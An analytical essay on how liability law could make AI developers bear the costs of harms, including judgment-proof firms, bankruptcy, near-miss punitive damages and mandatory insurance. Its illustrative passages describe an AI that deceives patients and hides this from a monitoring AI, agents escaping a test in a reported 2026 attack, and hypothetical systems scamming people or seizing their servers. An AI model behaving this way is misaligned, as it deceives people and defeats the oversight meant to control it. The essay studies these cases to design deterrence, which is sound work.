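States can sue without finding the victims or proving what each lost. In October 2026, two months after the states' settlement with Meta, eight attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share long identical passages and resemble many of the claims against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations and dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California's public nuisance claim also doesn't depend on any individual's loss (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

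A state can still act only if the company has broken a law, and usually only for its own residents. Attorneys general also choose their cases, and most of them have to win elections, so harm to children is an easy choice. They are much less likely to sue over 50 million adults each wasting ten minutes checking false AI answers, although at $24 an hour that adds up to the same $200 million. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this checking among the costs to AI users and notes that it is too spread out to price easily.

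### Asbestos and DES

Courts have sometimes changed their rules to reach slow or untraceable harms, and asbestos is the best-known example. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to it, usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in the fibres, so an ordinary time limit for suing would have expired long before most victims fell ill. Courts increasingly counted the time from diagnosis instead. In 1973, an American appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn Clarence Borel, who had begun installing insulation in 1936 and died before the ruling.

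Many victims had also worked for several employers and couldn't tell whose fibres had made them ill. In 2002, Britain's highest court allowed such workers to sue any employer that had carelessly and materially increased their risk.

Compensation for asbestos injuries came very late. The RAND Corporation estimated that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on them. Victims kept about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to legal and other costs. The largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, went bankrupt in 1982. Since the mid-1990s, the trust that took over its debts has paid about 5% to 10% of the value of each claim.

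None of this can have improved safety much in the 1940s. A company that discounts future costs at 12% a year treats a $1 billion bill due in 40 years as a cost of less than $11 million today. To expect such a bill, a manager at the time would also have had to foresee that courts would change the rules. The EU's 25-year deadline for slow injuries would still have been too short for many people with mesothelioma.

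The harm caused by DES was hard to trace to a particular company. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed this synthetic hormone to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and in 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. As many as 300 companies had sold much the same pill, and few mothers could remember decades later whose they had taken. Under the normal rule, a daughter who couldn't identify the company that made her mother's pills would have lost her lawsuit.

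In 1980, California's Supreme Court created *market-share liability*, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its share of sales. Suppose 1,000 daughters each have a loss of $1 million, and one company sold 20% of the pills. If records showed who made each pill, the company would pay $1 million to each of about 200 women, or $200 million in total. Under market-share liability, it pays the same total, but as $200,000 to each of the 1,000. The company may pay women harmed by other companies' pills, but its total bill matches the harm it did, which is all the accident model requires. New York adopted a version of the rule in 1989, after its legislature had given women who had missed the deadline to sue an extra year to do so.

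The rule could in principle help with a harm like AI-assisted theft, where the victim can't tell which model the thief used. But DES had two features that AI mostly lacks. The pills were interchangeable, whereas one developer's model may refuse a request that another's accepts. Charging both by market share would punish the careful developer for the other's carelessness. The cancer was also so rare in young women that DES was almost certainly the cause. But people were stealing bank logins long before AI, so a court would first have to work out how many thefts AI had caused.

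### Harms that are unprovable, lawful or unpriced

The slow social effects of AI don't become costs to the developer, for different reasons. Some cause damage that no victim can prove in her own case, some are legal, and some cause losses with no agreed value.

Weakened skill is an example of a harm that victims can't prove. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors whose ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% after three months of working with AI support. The study compared the same clinics before and after, so something else may have changed too. But suppose AI caused the drop, and these doctors now send home 78 of every 100 patients with a clear result, up from 72. Six patients in every 100 then have a growth that the doctors would once have found. If one of the 78 later falls ill, the chance that she was one of the six is about 8% on these numbers alone. A civil court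 normally requires more than 50%, so everyone who sued would lose, including the six. They would also struggle to say what the AI developer did wrong, since its product worked whenever the doctors used it.

Evidence of broader effects on skills and judgement is more limited. In a survey of 666 people, those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that people avoided effort on one task, not that their abilities suffered a lasting decline.

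Emotional dependence raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues put the second group at roughly 490,000 people, which implies about a million in the first. These estimates don't separate out people who would have been unwell anyway, and lonely or ill people may use chatbots more. Some studies of AI companions have found that users become lonelier, and others that they become less lonely or don't change. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends has very little evidence to show a jury, unlike a family whose child has died and left months of saved conversations.

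Job losses are easier to prove, but causing them is almost always lawful. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but others found declining employment among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A writer might well be able to show that a chatbot took her customers, but she would still lose in court because the law allows competitors to win customers by offering something cheaper.

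Developers don't bear the full cost when their models leave the public worse informed. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested. In another, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their errors included support for conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Although a person defamed by a chatbot can sue, a voter left slightly worse informed can't, because nobody has a right to accurate information from everyone. Damage to a country's shared stock of facts also has no market price.

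The harm from concentrated power hasn't even been measured. Antitrust law can make a company pay for overcharging its customers, but it has no way to price the harm of a government no longer needing its citizens' cooperation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks of the next five years. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks in general, and thought that developers and governments should do the most about them. These are opinions, as Saeri and colleagues make clear, and the people who join such a panel probably worry about AI more than most.

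The three obstacles need different remedies. Better records and larger studies would help with harm that can't be proved, and market-share liability might help a little. None of these would help with lost jobs, where only a legislature can change who bears the cost. A legislature can also set a sum in advance for harm that has no price, as American copyright law does with its minimum of $750 per work. That is at least a plausible guess for a copied book, but it is hard to imagine a plausible sum for a shift in political power.

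### Should anyone pay for ordinary change?

Some of these effects may not be harms that anyone should pay for. When a chatbot takes a writer's customer, the customer saves roughly what the writer loses. Economists distinguish such losses, which move money from one person to another, from injuries that leave society poorer. If the inventors of electric light had been forced to compensate candle makers, we might have waited a long time for it. Past automation caused serious hardship, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, but many workers' real wages later rose strongly.

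People also choose many of the things that change them. Drivers who follow satellite navigation get worse at reading maps, and most of them think the convenience is worth it. A developer that had to pay for every lost skill, changed opinion and bout of loneliness would be paying for its customers' own choices about how to live. Judges would also struggle to decide which of those changes were for the worse.

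I think this argument succeeds for most lost jobs, at least as a legal matter. It is weaker when displaced workers stay unemployed, because nobody else gains the output they would have produced. It fails for a patient whose tumour is missed because her doctor has become worse at finding them. She didn't choose the AI system, may not know it exists, and gets no saving in exchange for the missed diagnosis. Consent is also doubtful when the user is 13, or when a product is designed to be hard to stop using.

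A developer's incentives may be wrong even where nobody should pay damages. If a company can build either a product that maintains doctors' skills or one that lets them fade, it has no financial reason to prefer the first unless hospitals ask for it.

### People not yet born

The daughters in the DES cases were harmed before birth, but they could sue as adults because each could point to her own injury. Their children had less success in court. In 1991, New York's highest court rejected a claim on behalf of a girl whose grandmother had taken DES. The drug had damaged her mother's reproductive system, which allegedly led to the girl's premature birth and cerebral palsy. The judges accepted that she might have been hurt, but they feared that allowing her claim could lead to others for generations.

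People who will live a century from now can't sue today, and by the time they can, the company will probably be gone. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points to the environmental costs of AI, which companies pass on partly to future generations. (It also notes the objection that a special tax on AI's pollution would charge for it twice wherever general environmental taxes already apply.)

Harms to future people also raise a philosophical problem for damages, which are meant to put the victim where she would have been without the wrong. A technology that changes how people work and meet also changes who has children with whom. Many people alive in 2150 would never have existed if AI had developed differently, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off, even if their lives are worse than other people's would have been. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most philosophers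 think it can still be wrong to leave future people with worse lives, but a court can't explain why by comparing the victim's life with the one she would otherwise have had.

A legislature could appoint a guardian to sue now on behalf of future people, who can't sue for themselves, but the guardian would still have to prove a harm that hasn't happened yet. Waiting for proof would remove nearly all of the incentive, since a company that discounts at 12% a year values a $1 trillion bill due in a century at about $12 million.

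## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?

Victims who win in court can collect only what the company has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its full damages *judgment-proof*. One death or one leaked database won't put a large AI developer in that position, but a disaster might. A developer that knows this has less reason to prevent a disaster.

### A company can't lose more than it has

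Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to incentives. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of damage treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court can't take more than that. In the accident model, a company that has *w* to lose and might do harm *h* therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *w*)

where min(*h*, *w*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Once the harm exceeds what the company has, making it ten times worse doesn't change the company's decision.

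A hypothetical AI developer could cause a disaster that kills 20,000 people, a loss of $200 billion at $10 million per death. A precaution costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $400 million a year to $200 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. But a company with only $20 billion to lose expects to pay $40 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. It would be spending $100 million to save $20 million, so it declines. The company would need to have $100 billion at stake to break even on the precaution.

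Raising the damages doesn't help. Courts could multiply the award by five, the standard remedy when most harms go uncompensated, but a company with $20 billion can't pay $200 billion, let alone $1 trillion.

A judgment-proof company also takes on activities it shouldn't. If the system in the example earns $150 million a year, the company will run it without the precaution and expect a net gain of $110 million. Society loses $250 million a year when all the expected harm is included. It would still lose $150 million with the precaution, so the right decision is not to run the system at all.

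Negligence again does somewhat better than strict liability, because due care saves the company the whole $40 million it would otherwise expect to pay, not just half. That still isn't enough for a company with $20 billion, but one with $50 billion would now break even. (As before, the advantage shrinks if courts excuse careless companies from disasters that would have happened anyway.)

A judgment-proof company also won't want much insurance. If the company in the example didn't take the precaution, full cover would cost at least $400 million a year, and $360 million of that would pay for harm that otherwise falls on the victims.

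Trout describes a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. A company that could go bankrupt might lose the money it spends on care anyway, so care is cheaper for it than it looks. If a ruinous accident has a 50% chance of happening, each dollar of precaution costs the company only about 50 cents, and it might even take too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* adds that this excess can arise only when care makes accidents less likely, not when it just makes them smaller. It accepts that judgment-proof companies generally take too little care.

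For rare disasters, Beard's effect almost disappears. The developer in the example would get a discount of about $100,000 on its $100 million precaution, because there is only a 0.1% chance that it would have lost the money anyway.

### Oil drillers in Texas

The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from oil and gas. A driller that goes bankrupt can leave behind *orphan wells*, unplugged wells that can leak into groundwater. In an online appendix to a study of Texas drillers, the economist Judson Boomhower estimates that each orphan well does about $120,000 of damage. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each took in less than $27,000 a year.

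In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond or similar cover, so that someone else would pay for the clean-up if the driller couldn't. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so the companies that had to comply first weren't systematically different from the rest, a fact Boomhower (2019) used in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

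The requirement drove about 5% to 7% of all producers out of business in its first year, on top of the roughly 10% that would have left anyway. The share leaving rose from 17% the year before to 28% among the smallest fifth of producers, and stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. The smaller four-fifths of producers also cut output by about 5%, and larger producers with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

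| Environmental problem | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among companies leaving the industry | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per active rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The evidence on which companies left is stronger than the evidence on pollution, which comes mostly from comparing Texas before and after the law. Something else could have reduced blowouts at about the same time, and the comparison with Louisiana has a very wide margin of error. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers' violations fell while large drillers' barely changed, as one would expect if the small companies had been relying on bankruptcy.

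Part of the improvement came from careless companies closing rather than from companies becoming more careful. Those closures also count as a success if the companies' wells did more harm than the oil was worth. Boomhower thinks this may be true of some of the high-cost production that stopped.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A rich company can make itself harder to sue by giving its most dangerous work to a poor one. A chemical maker might hire a tiny contractor to handle a toxic solvent. If people fall ill 20 years later, the contractor may have no money or no longer exist.

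Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that slow diseases make it especially tempting to set up small firms to avoid lawsuits, because the bills are large and the company has years to prepare. They studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts made companies pay for more of these diseases. They link the change in the law to a substantial change in how many small corporations entered risky industries. Small firms start up for many reasons, so this link doesn't prove that anyone set them up to avoid lawsuits.

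More recent evidence supports this. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that American oil companies often sell their least profitable wells, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owner is less likely to plug them.

An AI developer could do something similar by having a thinly funded partner run its riskiest experiments. Courts sometimes hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary, but only reluctantly, and it is even harder to hold a developer responsible for a truly independent partner.

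### Which AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill?

In 2025, Trout asked which AI developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages. That is roughly the most liability insurance any company carries, so the figure is a limit on what insurers could cover, not a forecast of how bad an accident might be.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought that smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have the cash, but might have been able to raise it from investors. xAI had little revenue, but it had a large supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man.

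Those figures are now well out of date. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). In November 2026 the company set out to raise up to $64.4 billion by selling shares to the public (Dina, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares that month (The News International, *Anthropic IPO can break SpaceX's Wall Street record*, 2026).

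| Developer | Valuation in Trout's test | Latest valuation | $20 billion as a share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $852 billion | 6.7%, then 2.3% |
| Anthropic | $60 billion | $1.4 trillion | 33%, then 1.4% |

A company's valuation shows how much cash it could raise. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Its investors were therefore already covering a gap of about $20 billion a year. Both companies could probably survive Trout's test today, but only if investors thought the company would still be worth more after the accident than the $20 billion they put up for the victims.

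Incentives depend on everything the owners could lose, including profits they expect in later years. Trout criticises the simple judgment-proof model for leaving those profits out. Counting them, OpenAI and Anthropic have much more than $100 billion at stake, so both should buy the precaution in the example. The limit still applies to a larger disaster, such as one costing $10 trillion (a million deaths at $10 million each).

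| Who decides | Most they would pay each year to cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points | The same for a $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $20 billion at stake | $20 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI, with $852 billion | $200 million | $852 million |
| Anthropic, with $1.4 trillion | $200 million | $1.4 billion |
| Society | $200 million | $10 billion |

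These figures count damages as the company's only loss. After a disaster, customers might leave and governments might shut the company down before any court ruled. The owners would then lose most of the company's value even without a lawsuit, so the threat of damages would add little to their incentive to prevent harm, and the victims would have little left to collect.

Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets isn't the main thing distorting AI developers' incentives. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and he thinks the race for customers matters at least as much as the shortage of assets. I find this persuasive for a $20 billion accident, and more so now that valuations have risen. I find it much less persuasive for a $10 trillion accident, because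 even the richest developer would ignore most of the harm. A company that expects to fail unless it wins the race also has less to lose than its valuation.

### Bankruptcy and rescue

When a company owes more than it can pay, a bankruptcy court shares out what is left. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, explains that American law sorts creditors into ranked pools and that the lower pools go unpaid if the money runs out. Lenders with a claim on a particular asset, such as a data centre, generally get paid first from its value. Accident victims usually rank with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and shareholders come last.

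Suppose a failed developer's assets sell for $50 billion. It owes $30 billion to lenders whose loans are secured by those assets, $200 billion to victims and $20 billion to other ordinary creditors. The lenders are paid first, which leaves $20 billion for the remaining $220 billion of claims, or about 9 cents on the dollar. The victims get roughly $18 billion of the $200 billion they are owed.

A developer can therefore reduce what victims might collect by borrowing against its data centres. Boomhower notes that this wouldn't work for a Texas driller, because the state's claim for environmental costs ranks ahead of secured loans.

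The assets may also sell for much less than investors once thought they were worth, as Character.AI's did. Trout points out that much of an AI start-up's value lies in software and skilled staff, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

The government might rescue the developer before any of this happened. Trout thinks it would do so only if the disaster were large enough to need an emergency response and officials considered the industry too important to lose. American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as vital to the economy and national security. If a developer with $20 billion at stake expects a 50% chance of rescue, the precaution in the example saves it only $10 million a year.

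A government rescue weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster only if it protects the company's owners. If the government compensates the victims but lets the shareholders lose everything, the shareholders have as much reason as before to prevent the disaster. Rescue is also far from certain. Trout briefly examined the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little government charity towards the companies responsible. After the Three Mile Island and Fukushima accidents, the nuclear industry faced tougher regulation and public hostility.

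### When nobody is left to sue

In the worst cases, even a company that could pay would never have to. A disaster might kill everyone, leaving no one to sue, or destroy the government and its courts. If a developer used its AI systems to seize political power, courts might still exist but couldn't make it pay. Expected damages in all these cases are zero, so strict liability, negligence and punitive damages would all fail to deter the developer.

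The developer's staff would presumably die in the first kind of disaster too, which gives them a strong personal reason to avoid it but doesn't remove the externality. A founder might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death in return for enormous wealth and a place in history. About eight billion other people would face the same chance of death without the wealth or a say in the decision.

Trout hopes that work to prevent smaller catastrophes will also reduce the risk of the largest ones, since they may share causes. This is plausible when an AI agent escapes its developer's control, because the same safeguards could stop both a costly break-in and a far larger catastrophe. It is less plausible when a company deliberately seizes power.

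### A bill for catastrophes

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the model bill that the Future of Life Institute published for American states in July 2026, would void indemnities and make the developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes. 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure would each count as a catastrophe. The deaths needn't happen in one event, as long as one developer's models caused them within 12 months.

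The bill could work well for catastrophes near this threshold, because the developer could pay. At $10 million each, 100 deaths would cost $1 billion, which Anthropic takes in about every eight days at its recent rate. The bill also places this strict liability on developers, who usually have far more money than the small businesses that use their models.

For much larger catastrophes, it would add very little. About 85,000 deaths at the same price would use up OpenAI's entire valuation, and 140,000 would use up Anthropic's. The bill's findings justify strict liability partly on the grounds that victims and deployers can't absorb losses on this scale, but they don't mention that the developer might not be able to either. The bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance, a bond or a minimum amount of assets.

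Some of its provisions do make it easier for victims to collect compensation. All the large developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could still collect from the others if one went bankrupt. A parent company that runs a subsidiary's AI development day to day would also be liable, which would make it harder to avoid liability by putting dangerous work in a small company.

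Investors who don't manage the developer would owe nothing, however rich they are. According to Dina, Google, Nvidia and TSMC are among the main investors in Anthropic's share offering, and none would pay for harm done by Anthropic's models unless it also ran their development. This mostly preserves the ordinary rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Making shareholders liable for more than that would provide much more money for compensation, but it might make it hard for a new AI company to find investors.

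Developers that publish a model for anyone to download would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of its release. After that, someone could still use the model to cause a disaster, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary law.

Shavell's model suggests that some companies with limited assets would take more care under negligence than under the bill's strict liability. But under negligence, courts would have to define reasonable care, and careful developers would pay nothing for the harm they still caused. Adding an insurance or asset requirement to the bill seems better than giving up strict liability (the options are in "Can a future catastrophe be charged for today?").

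## Can a future catastrophe be charged for today?

Nobody can collect $200 billion from a company that has $20 billion, or sue over a disaster that has destroyed the courts. To make the developer bear that risk, someone has to charge for it before the catastrophe. The charge could follow a *near miss*, a limited accident caused by a failure that could have done far more harm. It could also come when the developer trains or releases the system, before it has hurt anyone.

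### Damages for what nearly happened

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts increase the damages for an accident to include the cost of a catastrophe that could have happened but didn't. The extra sum would be a form of punitive damages, but a developer would owe it even if it had not been malicious or reckless.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough willing patients, so it tricks and pressures people into joining and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. Some patients fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but whoever deployed the system couldn't have been sure of that beforehand. A system that deceives its overseers to fill a drug trial might also deceive them to pursue a larger goal.

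Weil sets out a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award, *S*, in the post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it at the time of training or release.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is all the payable harm the developer's conduct was likely to cause, on average.
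- *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure across all the payable harms.

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million. It also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a related small accident that would cost one victim $10 million, so the expected payable harm, *CT*, is $1 million. If this is the only kind of accident, the last term is 1, and the victim receives $100 million × 10, or $1 billion. A 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 billion costs the developer $100 million on average, which equals the risk it imposes on everyone else.

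The result depends on reading *CT* as the harm expected beforehand. The post defines it that way, but later says that juries would only have to estimate how much payable harm the system has actually done. On that second reading, *CT* is $10 million, the award falls to $100 million, and the developer expects to pay $10 million for a $100 million risk. The same gap appears in Weil's figures for the drug trial, where 100 patients lose $100,000 each and the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each patient gets $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. That charges the full risk only if the trial was certain to go wrong. Otherwise, a jury would also have to estimate how likely the accident had been and raise the award to match, much as courts would for harms that usually go uncompensated.

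The last term in the formula shifts punitive damages toward accidents with a higher *EP*. Suppose a release is expected to cause $5 million of harm through agents breaking into other people's computers, which has an *EP* of 1, and $5 million through botched refunds, which have an *EP* of 0. The average *EP* is 0.5. If *N* is $100 million, someone who loses $1 million to a break-in receives $20 million in punitive damages, while someone who loses a refund receives none.

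This would solve most of the problem with filters. In the earlier example, a flaw causes 20 small accidents a year and carries $100 million a year in expected harm from a disaster. The developer can repair the flaw or add a filter that stops 18 of the accidents but not the disaster.

| Choice | Cost of the work and ordinary damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 million | 20 × $5 million = $100 million | $110 million |
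| Add the filter | $3 million | 2 × $50 million = $100 million | $103 million |
| Repair the flaw | $8 million | None | $8 million |

With ordinary damages alone, the filter was the cheapest choice. Under Weil's formula, the filter saves the developer little, because the same $100 million is spread over fewer accidents. But a filter that stopped all 20 accidents would leave no victims to sue. If it cost less than $8 million, the developer would buy it without reducing the risk of disaster.

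### When no near miss comes first

The formula also works only if an accident happens before the catastrophe, because the charge has to be attached to one. The rarer these near misses are, the larger the award has to be, and eventually it exceeds what the company can pay. The table assumes the same $100 million risk and a developer with $20 billion to lose.

| Chance of a related small accident first | Award that would charge the full risk | What the developer expects to pay |
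|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 200 | $20 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $20 million |
| None | No case to bring | Nothing |

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, host Daniel Filan suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil answered that even a capable system might have narrow goals that make it careless about getting caught, or might try to seize control and fail. For instance, it could scam people to build up money and take over the server it runs on before someone shut it down. He added that it would be enough for each system to be very likely to have one near miss before any catastrophe, and that in principle no near miss has to happen, as long as developers expect one.

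*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) assumes that some catastrophes will be preceded by smaller harms that give warning, though Weil said he did not know how common such cases would be. He accepts that developers would have too little reason to prevent catastrophes that give no warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes his assumption more plausible than it was in 2024, since OpenAI's agents escaped a test, did limited damage and left a trail. The attack is weaker evidence about later systems, which may be better at hiding what they do.

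### Putting a figure on a tiny probability

To estimate *N*, Weil would have experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test how likely the system is to have the necessary capabilities, and how likely it is to cause the catastrophe if it has them. If both chances are 1%, the chance of a catastrophe happening that way is 1 in 10,000. Adding up these probabilities gives a minimum, because the experts will have missed some ways. They could use the accident to decide which ways to examine, but not to raise the probabilities, since the developer didn't know about the accident when it released the system.

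The amount added to *N* is extremely sensitive to the guessed probability of catastrophe. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, before counting any future generations. No existing test can distinguish a 1 in a million chance of human extinction from a 1 in a billion chance, but the first would add $80 billion to *N* and the second $80 million.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states it. A jury at least sees how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks regulators could avoid estimating the risk, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate any better.

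His other reply, in the AXRP interview, is that juries can be wildly inaccurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award. That holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. If it can't, even unbiased errors weaken deterrence. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, and 99 juries in 100 award nothing while the hundredth awards $100 billion. The average award is still $1 billion, but a developer with $20 billion would pay only $200 million on average.

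Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suspects that developers facing such unpredictable awards would find powerful lawyers a less risky investment than safety work. The outcome would depend largely on which expert the jurors believed, so a developer could reduce the damages it expects to pay without making anything safer.

### What American courts allow

Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which most victims of an AI accident couldn't prove. Constitutional due process also limits their size. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm. In 2003 it said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be acceptable.

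Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation. In the $10 million accident example, capping punitive damages at nine times compensation would limit them to $90 million instead of $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $9 million for its $100 million risk.

Weil doesn't expect judges to make the changes he wants. He said on the AXRP podcast that they had for decades ignored Polinsky and Shavell's more modest argument about punitive damages. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, and a statute would give developers notice of what they might owe, which due process partly exists to ensure. The Supreme Court might still object to the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

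A patient who lost $100,000 and received $20 million would profit from the accident, which might encourage other people to seek out similar accidents. Weil considers sending part of the award to an AI safety fund instead. The developer would pay the same amount, so its incentive wouldn't change.

### Rougher surcharges

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler charge before Weil did, in a blog post called *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control.) Hanson's idea is that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which the system tries to hide its plans or resist its owners and fails. The developer would pay

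*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*k*

*H* is the victims' loss, and a legislature would choose the minimum *M* and the multiplier *F*. The jury would count *k*, the number of eight possible warning signs that contributed to the harm. The signs are that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from outsiders, and that its owners monitored it negligently.

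Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 4. If an agent deceives people under negligent monitoring and does $10 million of harm, the case has three signs and the bill is $1.28 billion. If the jury finds that the agent also had a wide range of tasks, the bill rises to $5.12 billion.

With a fixed formula, jurors would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and a developer could work out its likely bill in advance. But Weil objected on AXRP that a system may be only "sorta kinda" self-improving, and that giving every sign the same weight is arbitrary. Nearly $4 billion would depend on one label, so lawyers would certainly argue about it. Weil would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone found a good enough one.

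Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, examine charging makers more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents in general. Their model covers partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars, which can injure outsiders in ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. The surcharge can leave society better off, even when it reduces research, because it discourages the maker from giving the machine too much autonomy.

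Charging extra for ordinary harm gives developers less reason to fund research aimed only at the extreme risk. Suppose a maker's cars do $50 million of ordinary harm a year and carry an extreme risk with an expected cost of $100 million. A court charges three times the ordinary harm, so the maker pays $150 million, which covers both. A $20 million project that halves both risks saves the maker $75 million. If the project halves only the extreme risk, it saves society $50 million but saves the maker nothing, because its cars still have just as many ordinary accidents.

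In the version for *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that liability can't produce the efficient result when research targets extreme risk, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better. Weil's formula is meant to avoid this problem by reducing the award when *N* falls. It would succeed only if jurors could tell that the research had worked, which is hard to show for a disaster that has never happened.

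### Making developers buy insurance

An insurer collects its premium before anything goes wrong, and the premium has to cover the losses the insurer expects. If there is a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, the developer pays $20 million this year, plus the insurer's margin. The insurer sets the premium using its own estimate of the risk instead of the developer's.

Weil would require more insurance cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy would have to persuade its investors to put up the money, or not release the model. The regulator would set the amount of cover instead of approving or rejecting the release.

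An insurer covers only what its customer might owe, so a developer that isn't liable for a harm has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, raised this objection to a draft report for California that suggested insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

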